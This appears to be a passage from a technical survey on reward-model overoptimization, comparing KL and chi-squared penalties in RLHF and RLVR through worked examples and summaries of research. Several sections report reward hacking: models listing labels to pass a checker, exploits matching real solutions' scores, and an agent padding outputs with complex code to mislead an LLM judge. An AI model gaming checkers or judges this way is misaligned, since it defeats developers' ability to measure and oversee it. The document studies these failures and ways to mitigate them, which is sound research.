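When V is between −h and h, P(X > r − v) hardly varies. For example, if the error has a power-law tail with index 3 and the cut-off is 1,000, a response with V = 2 is only 0.6 per cent more likely to pass than one with V = 0. Values of V below −h are too rare to matter. Passing with V between h and r − h requires both V and X to be fairly large, which is far less likely than one enormous X. Values above r − h are enormous, and the condition on V's tail makes their probability negligible. The responses that pass therefore have essentially the original distribution of V.

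If the error is instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a response with V = 2 is about 80 million times more likely to pass a cut-off of 10 than one with V = 0. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues shows that, for independent errors with tails this light, E[V | U > r] goes to infinity as r increases, provided V has a finite average and no upper limit. By the mixture argument, the true reward also goes to infinity as a chi-squared penalty vanishes, and their Theorem 4 gives a similar result for KL. So weakening the penalty is not harmful in itself.

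Whether the error is independent of the true reward V matters as much as how heavy the error's tail is. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V, yet the true reward does not grow without limit. Very high scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1, because only those have any error. Kwa and colleagues state that the true reward tends to zero, but their distributions give a limit of 1, because a response with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score. In either case, a reward model that was more accurate on the best responses led to a worse outcome than one with the same error everywhere.

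The limit in Theorem 5 still applies when f is steeper. For a penalty that grows like the k-th power of the density ratio, the optimal weights are proportional to max(0, U − s)^(1/(k − 1)). These weights also rise from zero at a cut-off, so the optimum is a mixture of cut-off policies. The mixing weights differ, but the cut-offs still go to infinity as β goes to zero, so the result covers every k that the error's tail allows.

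These results describe a limit that a developer may never get near. Kwa and colleagues ran a simulation that gives some idea of how far away it is. They drew N samples of independent V and X, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and kept the sample with the highest U. This procedure, best-of-N, makes any response at most N times as likely as before. With normal errors, the true reward rose steadily as N increased to 65,536. With lognormal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it rose at first and then declined. In five of the six combinations of distributions, the decline began at an N of roughly 100 to 1,000. Best-of-N uses neither penalty, so the simulation gives no threshold for β, but an ordinary computing budget is enough to draw this many samples.

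Supporters of chi-squared also have a version of the warning in their own theory. Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall in true reward, relative to a good comparison policy π*, by a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

Here ε² is the mean squared error of the reward model under the reference policy, and the coverage C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference policy. The middle term grows as the penalty gets stronger, and the last term grows as it gets weaker. As β goes to zero, the last term goes to infinity and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is smallest when β is about ε/√C.

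### The first effect of training

At the start of training the penalty is strong and the policy barely moves. Here f hardly matters, provided that it is smooth. For large β every density ratio is close to 1, so the general formula for the optimum reduces to

t ≈ 1 + (U − E_π₀[U])/(β · f″(1)).

The second derivative f″(1) is 1 for both KL and half of chi-squared. Multiplying by V and averaging gives the change in true reward,

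E_π[V] − E_π₀[V] ≈ Cov(U, V)/β,

with the covariance taken under the reference policy. A divergence with another value of f″(1) gives the same result at a different coefficient. The squared Hellinger divergence, for which *EMA Policy Gradient* lists the optimum as (1 − (U − λ)/β)^(−2), has f″(1) = ½. It therefore acts at first like KL with half the coefficient. For small departures, in other words, changing the divergence does nothing that changing β could not do, which is what the critics say.

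The approximation requires the scores to have finite variance for chi-squared, and the average of exp(U/β) to be finite for KL. A strictly heavy-tailed reward therefore has no region of small departures under KL. In practice the set of responses is finite, so all these averages exist, but the region may start only at an extremely large β.

The two penalties separate in the next term of the expansion. For KL it is

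Cov((U − E_π₀[U])², V)/(2β²),

and for chi-squared it is zero until some response reaches zero probability. A rare bad response with a huge score makes this covariance negative, by an amount proportional to the square of the score.

Under a KL penalty, the rate at which true reward changes with 1/β equals the covariance of the proxy score U and the true reward V under the trained policy. As bad responses with high scores become common, a high score no longer indicates a good response. The covariance then falls from positive to negative, and true reward peaks where it crosses zero. Under a chi-squared penalty, the rate stays equal to the covariance under the reference policy for as long as the exact result holds, however common those responses become.

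### One rare error at three sizes

The artificial example with three answers shows how much the results can differ between a strong penalty and a weak one. Half of the reference policy's answers are again poor (U = V = 0), half are good (U = V = 1) and one in a million is faulty (V = 0), but the faulty answer's score is now R instead of 20. The reference policy's true reward is 0.5, so the largest possible gain is 0.5. The figures below are calculated from the formulas for the optimal policies, with penalties of β · KL and (β/2) · chi-squared, not measured in an experiment.

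| Score R of the faulty answer | Covariance of U and V | Largest gain with KL | KL gain gone at | Largest gain with chi-squared | Chi-squared gain gone at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.23, at β = 0.92 | β = 0.70 | 0.50, at β = 0.5 | β = 0.000018 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | 0.000002, at β = 62,000 | β = 38,000 | 0.33, at β = 0.6 | β = 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.25 | none | – | none | – |

For R = 10, the true reward under KL peaks at 0.73 and drops to 0.008 when β is lowered to 0.5. At the same coefficient, the true reward under chi-squared is 0.99998. It also falls to 0.5 if β is lowered far enough, but this takes a β about 28,000 times smaller than its best value, whereas under KL a reduction of about a quarter is enough.

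Rescaling the reward therefore has a much larger effect under KL than under chi-squared. Suppose a developer has found the best coefficient for each penalty and then switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as large. This halves the effective β. The true reward drops from 0.73 to below 0.002 under KL, but changes by about 0.00002 under chi-squared.

Comparing coefficients can exaggerate chi-squared's advantage, because chi-squared usually needs a smaller β to reach the same proxy reward. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the proxy reward by 3 takes a β of 0.33 with KL and 0.0029 with chi-squared. A threshold at a much smaller coefficient may therefore reflect only a difference in scale. Comparing the penalties at equal proxy reward is fairer. In the example with R = 10, the average proxy reward is 1.00 at both the KL peak and the chi-squared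 peak, but the true reward is 0.73 with KL and 0.99998 with chi-squared, a gap that comes from the shape of the penalty.

When R = 100,000, the KL penalty is nearly useless. Keeping the exponential weight on the faulty answer under control requires a β comparable to R, and with a β that large the policy barely favors good answers over poor ones. Chi-squared still raises the true reward to 0.83, although one answer in six is then faulty and the average proxy reward is about 16,700. This result depends on the faulty answer's true reward, which is 0 here. If it were below −2, the covariance would be negative, and chi-squared would lower the true reward at every β.

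At R = 1,000,000 the covariance is negative even if the faulty answer is worthless. That answer raises the reference policy's average score by 1, to 1.5. The good answer scores 1, which is below average, so training makes it less likely from the start. Training with either penalty lowers the true reward at every coefficient, so a developer limited to these two does best not to train on this reward.

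### Tying the coefficient to the spread of the scores

Supporters of chi-squared can answer the point about rescaling by rescaling the coefficient too. In the objective of Laidlaw and colleagues, the coefficient of √χ² is σ_U√(1 − r²), where σ_U is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. Multiplying all scores by ten therefore multiplies the coefficient by ten and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In their experiments, they searched over fixed multiples of σ_U for the chi-squared coefficient.

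In the formula, σ_U√(1 − r²) is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy reward left over after a straight-line fit on the true reward. The best β in Huang and colleagues' bound, ε/√C, is likewise proportional to the size of the reward model's error. Both suggest using a stronger penalty when the reward model is less accurate.

With the square root of χ² as the penalty, a coefficient of σ_U or more leaves the reference policy as the best choice, because the gain in proxy reward is at most σ_U√χ² by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With any smaller coefficient, the objective keeps improving as the policy moves away from the reference, at least until some response reaches zero probability. The recommended coefficient is always smaller than σ_U because r is positive, so it always takes the policy to or past the edge of the region where the true gain is exactly r times the proxy gain. Each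 optimum of this objective is also an optimum under the ordinary chi-squared penalty for some β, so the results about weak penalties carry over.

Scaling by σ_U solves the problem of units, but the estimate of σ_U can be badly wrong. In the example with R = 100,000, the true σ_U is 100, almost all of it from the faulty answer. A developer who estimates σ_U from 10,000 sampled answers has only a 1 per cent chance of seeing a faulty one and will normally get 0.5. If the developer uses the (β/2) · chi-squared penalty with β set to a tenth of σ_U, the true value gives β = 10 and a small gain of 0.02, but the estimate gives β = 0.05, at which every answer is faulty. So the method is least reliable when a few very rare answers account for most of the spread, and those are the errors for which chi-squared has the largest theoretical advantage over KL.

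If the scores follow a power law with an index of 2 or less, the standard deviation is infinite and estimates of it keep growing with the sample size. If the covariance between U and V is negative, as at R = 1,000,000, a larger coefficient reduces the loss but does not eliminate it. Developers also do not know r, so they must search for the right multiple of σ_U without a measure of true reward.

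### Stretching and compressing the scores

Matching the coefficient to the spread of the scores protects only against multiplying them by a constant. A transformation that keeps the order of the scores but stretches the high ones can completely cancel the advantage of chi-squared. If a developer replaces U with a suitable multiple of exp(U/β), the chi-squared optimum for the new scores is the same policy as the KL optimum for the old ones. This is the reverse of the identity in *EMA Policy Gradient*. So no f-divergence is robust by itself, because the protection depends on both the penalty and the scale used for the reward model's scores.

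Compressing the scores has the opposite effect and can make a heavy-tailed reward safe to use with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback when the true reward is also heavy-tailed. A stock-trading agent trained on clipped profits, for example, gets no extra reward for very large gains and no extra penalty for very large losses. Clipping does less harm when the raw reward only approximates the intended one. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

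Sriraman and Block avoid the dependence on scale by using the f-divergence with f(t) = max(0, t − M), which penalizes a response only when it becomes more than M times as likely as under the reference policy. They prove that, if the coefficient is at least as large as the range of the scores, the optimal policy samples only from the top 1/M of responses by score, in the same relative proportions as the reference policy. A developer can approximate this by drawing N responses from the reference policy and picking one at random from the best N/M. The result depends only on the ranking of the scores, so order-preserving transformations don't change it.

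With M = 2, this rule gives a true reward of 0.999998 in the three-answer example for any R, even R = 1,000,000, where neither KL nor chi-squared can help. The small-departure result does not apply because f is flat around t = 1. Sriraman and Block also prove a result for win rate, the chance that a response beats one from the reference policy. For any factor c, there is a case in which chi-squared, at its best coefficient, falls short of a good comparison policy by at least c times as much as the top-fraction rule does at its best M.

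Like every other penalty, the rule allows overoptimization if a developer relaxes it enough. In the example, the true reward is about 1 − M/1,000,000, so it falls back to 0.5 when M reaches 500,000 and to zero when M reaches a million. The general bound of Sriraman and Block contains a similar term, M times the rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about pairs of responses. A developer who uses the rule doesn't have to account for the scale of the scores, but must still choose M without seeing the true reward.

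## Reward errors for which the choice of divergence matters little

In the example with the faulty answer, chi-squared does better than KL because one very rare answer has a hugely inflated score. The advantage shrinks or disappears with three other kinds of reward model error, none of which requires a heavy tail. An exploit may earn exactly the same score as a real solution. True reward may decline at scores that are high but not extreme. Or the reward model may be accurate on everything the reference policy normally produces and wrong about the rare answers that training is meant to make more likely.

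### Exploits that score the same as real solutions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a checking program replaces the learned reward model. The checker runs tests or compares the final answer with a known one, then gives a score of 1 or 0. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) describe a typical flaw. They asked models to infer a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", from labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often listed each example's label instead, and the checker accepted the lists because it tested only the labels.

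At the optimum for any strictly convex f, responses with equal scores have equal density ratios to the reference policy, so the penalty cannot separate an exploit from a solution with the same score. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) state the KL version as a known result in *Wrong the Same Way*. At every penalty strength β, exploits make up the same fraction of the accepted answers to a prompt as under the reference policy.

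Suppose the reference policy solves a coding problem 1 per cent of the time, passes the tests with an exploit 0.1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Under the optimal policy, ten in eleven passing answers are real solutions, for any coefficient β and any f. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy passes 99.6 per cent of the time with a β · KL penalty and 12 per cent of the time with a (β/2) · chi-squared penalty. With the chi-squared penalty, it reaches 100 per cent at β = 0.011. The two penalties produce the same policies at different coefficients, so replacing KL here amounts to changing β, as the critics claim.

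If a solution is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, true reward rises from 0.01 to 0.91 as the penalty weakens, and it never falls. If an exploit does more than ten times as much harm as a solution does good, the average passing answer is worse than a failure, and training lowers true reward at every penalty coefficient. Neither case has an overoptimization threshold that another divergence could move. Only a better checker or a better reference policy changes the outcome. A defender of chi-squared could fairly reply that nobody proposed it for this case, because scores of 0 and 1 have no tail.

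### Why training can do worse than the optimum

Actual training takes many small gradient steps, often with no penalty, and need not keep the reference ratio. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* works through a model with one solution, one exploit and one failing answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Without a penalty, the logarithm of the ratio of exploits to solutions changes at the rate

(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

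where p_H is the probability of the exploit, p_G that of the solution and p their sum. The more common of the two therefore gains on the other. Solving the equations for the coding problem shows that exploits shrink from one in eleven passing answers to about one in a thousand by the time 99 per cent of answers pass. If exploits start at 1 per cent and solutions at 0.1 per cent, the solutions shrink to one in a thousand instead.

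Training a neural network on one prompt can also change its answers to others, because they share parameters. Li and colleagues studied this with a small transformer and 64 multiplication problems, for which they could compute the probability of every answer. In every run, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. In the starting model, about 13 per cent of accepted answers were wrong. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5 per cent, because each wrong answer was rewarded on one problem and went unrewarded on all the others. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, it ended at 16 per cent, with large differences between runs. At a learning rate three times higher, it rose by 60 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the network, the result no longer depended on how many problems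 shared a wrong answer.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* reports a more extreme result with a language model of half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker tested only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the correct last two digits, so copying the hint passed. The initial demonstrations contained equal numbers of correct answers and exploits, so if the model had kept this ratio, about half of its passing answers would have been correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, a training method that compares several answers to the same prompt, 99.4 per cent of answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2 per cent were correct.

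Not every flawed checker has this effect. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the three or so tests that come with each task and once with about a hundred extra tests. Zhang used no KL penalty and fixed the main analysis before collecting the data. After 400 steps, the model trained on the weaker tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on held-out tasks. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training, and the model already produced the same wrong outputs before training. These errors differed from task to task, and errors of that kind were less dangerous in the experiment by Li and colleagues. But Zhang's models were small and the training was short.

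A penalty pulls training back towards the reference ratio, which may be better or worse than the ratio training would reach without the penalty. When each wrong answer was accepted on just one problem, Li and colleagues found that raising the KL coefficient to 0.3 cancelled the fall in exploits and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. A chi-squared penalty has the same ratio at its optimum, so there is no reason to expect it to pull training in a better direction.

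A chi-squared penalty gives a stronger guarantee than KL against rare exploits when training stops short of the optimum. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that exact gradient ascent from the reference policy keeps the KL divergence below (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting pass rate. For the coding problem, this bound guarantees that exploits stay below about 10 per cent of answers only if β is at least 2.7, and at β = 2.7 the KL optimum passes only 1.6 per cent of the time. The same argument for chi-squared guarantees the same ceiling at β = 0.2, where the optimum passes 6.5 per cent of the time. These pass rates are too low for either guarantee to be of much practical use.

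Distinguishing exploits from correct answers that receive the same score takes information that the score does not contain. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method relying only on the training record, including any fixed penalty, can guarantee fewer exploits without also losing correct answers. When the experimenters checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the gradient, 95.2 per cent of test answers were correct. Improving the checker can also work. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its outputs with complex code that caused the language model judging them to score them wrongly, and adding a style check stopped this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a checker that agreed with a reference panel 92 per cent of the time, instead of 76 to 82 per cent, reduced exploitation but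 did not eliminate it.

### Errors that depend on the true reward

When scores differ, m(u), the reference policy's average true reward on responses with score u, determines what training can achieve. Suppose m rises with the score, then falls all the way to the highest score. If the set of responses is finite, training with KL, chi-squared or the other power penalties overoptimizes. As β approaches zero, almost all the probability ends up on the two highest scores and then moves from the second-highest to the highest, where true reward is lower. Forward KL can be an exception, because it removes low-scoring responses so slowly that the benefit of removing them may outweigh the loss from this final shift.

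In this example, proxy scores have light tails: they are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. A response that scores u has a true reward of u − u²/4, so true reward peaks at a score of 2. To show how much the penalty matters, the table compares the optimal policies under different penalties at the same gain in proxy reward.

| Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward, KL | Gain in true reward, chi-squared |
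|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| 5 | −1.25 | −1.02 |

Chi-squared does better in every row because its scores are less spread out around their average, so fewer lie far beyond the peak. But both penalties pass the peak at a proxy gain of about 2 and lose the whole improvement at about 4. They look much less alike when compared by coefficient, because the improvement is gone at β = 0.25 for KL and at about 0.00002 for chi-squared.

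The most any policy can gain in this example is 1.25, by giving only responses that score exactly 2. KL reaches 80 per cent of that limit and chi-squared 95 per cent. This difference is an argument for chi-squared, as is the earlier result that true reward rises in proportion to proxy reward while every response keeps some probability, however the error depends on V. The limit comes from the reward model, though. If developers corrected the scores so that m kept rising, the gain under either penalty could exceed 1.25.

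Kwa and colleagues attribute the overoptimization observed in earlier work to this kind of dependence, and they propose looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people prefer. They also allow for other explanations, for example that the earlier reward models had heavy-tailed errors after all.

The function m also explains why the gain stays bounded in the counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, where only responses with V between −1 and 1 have error. There, m is about 0.9 at a score of 1.8, drops to about 0.3 at a score of 4, and then climbs slowly towards 1 without exceeding it. A policy whose density ratio depends only on the score therefore cannot raise true reward above 1, whichever divergence the penalty uses.

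Theorists of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, have disagreed about how much tails matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal determines whether overoptimizing the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and defines its cases by the average true reward above a rising cut-off on the measure. In the strong case, this average falls to its minimum. In the benign case, it still reaches its maximum even though the correlation between the measure and the goal vanishes above the cut-off, so a vanishing correlation at high scores does not by itself prove harm.

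In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested misranking on a task for which they could compute true reward exactly. A model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the facts that decided it. One flawed checker measured only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, its score was 0.940, but true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward raised true reward to 0.871.

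Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each checker ranked the worse of two explanations higher. This flawed checker did so about a fifth of the time. A language-model judge whose errors mostly preserved the ranking did no harm. In replications with other models and software, true reward under the flawed checker again ended below that of the exact-reward control in all ten runs, although the size of the loss varied. The flawed checker's scores were bounded, so a heavy tail cannot explain the loss.

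### Errors on answers that the reference policy rarely gives

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on responses from the reference policy or a similar policy. An error of size R on a response with probability q adds qR² to the mean squared error, so a rare response can have a very wrong score with little effect on the measured accuracy. Low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with the best possible policy.

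Suppose the reference policy gives a poor answer (U = V = 0) half the time and an ordinary good answer (U = V = 1) half the time. One answer in a million is excellent (U = V = 2), and another one in a million is an exploit with a proxy reward of 2.5 and a true reward of 0. The correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.99999, and the root-mean-square error is 0.0025. But no coefficient gives a true reward above 0.99 with KL or about 1.00 with chi-squared, although 2 is possible, so the regret is about 1 under both penalties.

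The excellent answer and the exploit are equally rare, so a penalty weak enough to make the excellent answer common also makes the exploit common. With chi-squared at β = 0.000002, about 38 per cent of answers are excellent and 62 per cent are exploits, for an average true reward of 0.75, which is worse than giving the ordinary good answer every time. Changing the exploit's score to 0 barely affects the measured accuracy, but it lets both penalties bring true reward close to 2. In this setting, the quality of the reward model matters far more than the choice of divergence.

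The comparison changes if the aim is only to avoid a disaster. Suppose the excellent answer does not exist, and the exploit has a probability of one in a trillion and a score of 35. The root-mean-square error is only 0.000035, yet at β = 1 the KL optimum produces the exploit in more than 99 per cent of answers. The chi-squared optimum produces it in fewer than one in ten billion. Low training error therefore does not make a model trained with a KL penalty safe, whereas a chi-squared penalty with a fixed coefficient does limit the damage. This is the strongest argument for chi-squared, and it applies to developers who want to refine what a model already does fairly often.

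Liu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover responses to which the reference policy gives zero probability. KL and chi-squared both rule out these responses, because each becomes infinite if the trained policy gives one any probability. Total variation and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stay finite, so a high enough score can lead the policy to produce them. The choice between KL and chi-squared therefore makes no difference for these responses, and under either penalty the policy cannot learn to produce a good one.

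## Guarantees when the reward model is learned from limited data

A reward model can be wrong about rare answers because people compared too few of them. The theory of learning from a fixed set of comparisons studies this source of error. It assumes nothing about tails, but it usually assumes that the true reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, which limits how large an error can be. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ask whether overoptimization is unavoidable because the data contain too little information, or whether a better algorithm could prevent it with the same data. They show that every algorithm suffers some loss, but that a chi-squared penalty can bring this loss close to the minimum, including in some cases where no KL coefficient can.

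### Coverage

The coverage of a policy, C = 1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀), is also its average density ratio over its own responses. Despite the name, a large value means that data from the reference policy cover π poorly. The reference policy has a coverage of 1. If a policy samples only from the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, in their original proportions, its coverage is 10.

Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a certain strange text once in a trillion times. A policy that always gives the good answer has a coverage of 2, and one that always gives the strange text has a coverage of a trillion. Some guarantees require a number of comparisons proportional to the worst policy's coverage, which here is a trillion. Even an algorithm that maximizes the learned reward without any penalty has such a guarantee, but these guarantees are nearly useless for language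 models, which can always produce some text that the data don't cover.

Other guarantees depend only on the coverage of the policy that the developer wants to match. In the example, the number of comparisons needed to do nearly as well as the good answer would be proportional to that answer's coverage, which is 2, regardless of what strange texts exist. If such a guarantee holds for every comparison policy at once, it also holds for the reference policy, so training cannot make the model much worse than it was before. Huang and colleagues use this kind of guarantee as the test of whether an algorithm is robust to overoptimization.

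### Why reward error and divergence multiply

The argument for chi-squared rests on the earlier limit on the average error, which follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality because E_π₀[t²] = 1 + χ²:

E_π[|X|] = E_π₀[t · |X|] ≤ √((1 + χ²(π ‖ π₀)) · E_π₀[X²]).

Comparisons reveal only differences between scores, so Huang and colleagues apply the inequality to the error in the estimated score difference between a response from π and one from π₀.

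The bound is proportional to the reward model's root-mean-square error times the square root of the coverage, which measures how far the policy departs from the reference policy. Neither factor dominates in general. Halving the error lowers the bound as much as dividing the coverage by four. In this theory the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons allow four times the coverage with the same bound.

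KL has no such inequality. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of faulty response by a full point and is otherwise exact. If its root-mean-square error is 0.01, the reference policy produces such responses once in 10,000 times. The table shows the average error when a policy produces them as often as a divergence limit allows. The limits are 1.72 for chi-squared and 1 for KL, the divergences of a policy that samples only from the best 37 per cent of responses.

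| Root-mean-square error under the reference policy | Average error, chi-squared limit | Average error, KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.0013 | 0.095 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00013 | 0.068 |

With bounded errors, KL does limit the damage, but that limit improves only logarithmically as the reward model's error falls. Making the model a hundred times more accurate divides the average error by a hundred under chi-squared but by less than three under KL. In this case, improving the reward model, which critics of chi-squared recommend instead of changing the penalty, helps much more with the chi-squared limit in place.

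The critics are right that no penalty can remove the dependence on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for every algorithm that sees only the reference policy and the learned reward. For any coverage C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε², and a comparison policy with coverage at most C that beats the algorithm by at least

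¼ · √(C · ε²).

At a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a coverage of 100, for example, the unavoidable loss is 0.025.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(V₁ − V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the answers' scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At the KL optimum, an answer with density ratio t has a score of β log t plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can replace the difference in scores with β log t₊ − β log t₋, where t₊ and t₋ are the density ratios of the preferred and rejected answers. It then adjusts the policy to make people's choices as probable as possible.

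Chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO, replaces log t in this formula with

φ(t) = t + log t.

It also clips the resulting difference to between −2R and 2R. The function φ is the derivative of f(t) = ½(t − 1)² + t log t, so the change amounts to using KL plus half of chi-squared as the penalty.

This shortcut would not work with chi-squared alone. Its optimum gives zero probability to every response that scores below a cut-off, so the exact rewards of those responses can't be recovered from the policy. Adding KL solves this, because log t goes to minus infinity as t goes to zero, so every response keeps some probability. Huang and colleagues show that the weight on the KL part can be as small as the developer likes without changing the guarantee. The chi-squared part provides the protection by keeping the density ratio below about 1 + R/β, whereas under KL alone the ratio can reach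 about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million, up to constant factors.

The main theorem has three assumptions:

- People choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, with a true reward between 0 and R, and both answers in each comparison come from the reference policy.
- The set of candidate policies includes the one that is optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
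- For every candidate policy, βφ(t) differs by at most B between any two answers to the same prompt.

Let n be the number of comparisons, M the number of candidate policies and δ the allowed probability of failure, and define ε² = B² · e^(4R) · log(M/δ)/n. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's shortfall in true reward against any comparison policy with coverage C is at most a constant times

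√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β.

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for a given reward model, but it expresses the error in terms of the amount of data. The last term shows that chi-squared fits the problem because the penalty eventually grows faster than the error. The trained policy's error is at most ε√(1 + χ²), while the penalty subtracts (β/2)χ² from its score, so the error minus the penalty never exceeds roughly ε²/β + β, however far the policy moves.

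Developers who replace the KL penalty still have to choose β. If they set β to ε/√C, the shortfall is proportional to √(C/n). If they don't know C, they can make β proportional to ε, which gives a somewhat weaker bound, proportional to C/√n. For policies built from a class of reward models, a single best β achieves the stronger rate against all comparison policies at once, but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find it from the data.

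The theorem describes how the shortfall changes with n, but it doesn't give usable sample sizes, because the factor e^(2R) that multiplies the first term is about 22,000 at R = 5. Huang and colleagues regard this exponential dependence on R as intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. If one answer is far better than another, nearly everyone chooses it, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate from their choices.

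The first two assumptions also exclude much of the original concern about imperfect rewards. In the theorem, the true reward is whatever reward generates people's choices. If raters reliably prefer flattery, flattery counts as true reward, and more comparisons teach the model to flatter. The theorem covers errors from too little data, but not errors from biased raters or from a class of models too limited to represent the true reward.

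Even with unlimited data, the guarantee fails if no single score can explain people's preferences, for example because they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The natural goal is then a policy that does best against its strongest opponent. Huang and colleagues construct two such problems in which some optimal policy makes no response more than twice as likely as the reference policy does. Every algorithm still misses the goal by at least 1/8 on average on one of the two problems, however many comparisons it sees. Huang and colleagues also give an iterated version of χPO with a weaker guarantee, which requires the data to cover a nearly best reply to each policy an opponent might use.

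### A case in which every KL coefficient fails

Huang and colleagues show in an appendix that even a well-chosen KL coefficient cannot always match chi-squared. If it could, the objection that a new divergence only moves the overoptimization threshold would hold. Their counterexample has two equally common prompts with four possible answers each, and n comparisons.

On one prompt, the reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, with a true reward of 0.5. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n). One is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. The remaining answer is worth 0. With a probability of at least 6 per cent, the data contain neither rare answer. The data then fit equally well whichever rare answer is worth 1, and in the proof the algorithm may choose the wrong one. A policy that always gives the safe answer has a coverage of only 2, so a robust algorithm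 should do nearly as well as that policy.

If β is at most 1/(2 log n), the KL optimum gives the wrong rare answer far too often and loses at least 1/16 of a point on average over the two prompts. A larger coefficient would solve the problem on this prompt alone, because the loss at β = 1/log n is about 1/√n.

This solution fails on the other prompt, where the safe answer is worth only log 2/(2 log n) and the other answers are worth nothing. If β is 1/(2 log n) or more, the KL optimum gives the safe answer at most two-thirds of the time, and the average loss over both prompts is at least log 2/(16 log n). A β large enough to limit the effect of the false outlier is too large for the policy to reliably choose a slightly better answer over a worse one. χPO, with β proportional to 1/√n, has a loss of at most a constant times 1/√n.

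The next table gives the smallest loss possible over all values of β when the learner has chosen the wrong rare answer. The figures come from the formulas for the optimal policies under penalties of β · KL and (β/2) · chi-squared.

| Number of comparisons n | Smallest loss, KL | Smallest loss, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.00036 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.0000052 |

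The penalties therefore differ in the best true reward they can reach, not just in the coefficient at which overoptimization begins. The rewards here are bounded, so the result doesn't depend on a heavy tail. But it relies on an example that changes with n, because the value of the second safe answer shrinks as the data grow. On any fixed version of the example, a policy trained with the KL penalty would eventually learn the right answers, though perhaps very slowly.

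The formal result covers two algorithms. The first is DPO with an added term that rewards the policy for keeping the reference policy's responses likely. The second chooses a reward function by combining its fit to the data with the highest KL-penalized value any policy can reach under it, then returns the policy that reaches that value. The result also covers the case where the extra terms have zero weight, which reduces the algorithms to plain DPO and ordinary KL-penalized RLHF.

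Not every method with a KL penalty fails in this way. A related method judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well, then picks the best policy. It also uses KL, but its guarantee depends only on the comparison policy's coverage. However, it is difficult to implement for language models. The failure comes from relying on KL as the only protection, and Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between DPO and χPO in a small summarization experiment.

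### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training the policy. Its coverage is at most N, because it makes no response more than N times as likely. By the inequality above, its average error is at most √(N · ε²), where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error for the prompt.

Huang and colleagues prove that this growth with N can really happen. For every N above a small constant, there is a case in which best-of-N loses at least about √(N · ε²) against a well-covered policy, up to logarithmic factors. Their upper bound on the loss is proportional to

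R · C · log(R/ε)/N + √(N · ε²).

As N grows, the first term falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a good response, but the second rises because the sample is also more likely to include a badly overrated one. The best N leaves a loss of order ε^(2/3), and the lower bounds show that no choice of N improves on this in general. Ignoring constants, coverage and logarithms, the loss at ε = 0.001 is about 0.01, compared with 0.001 for an algorithm that achieves the optimal rate.

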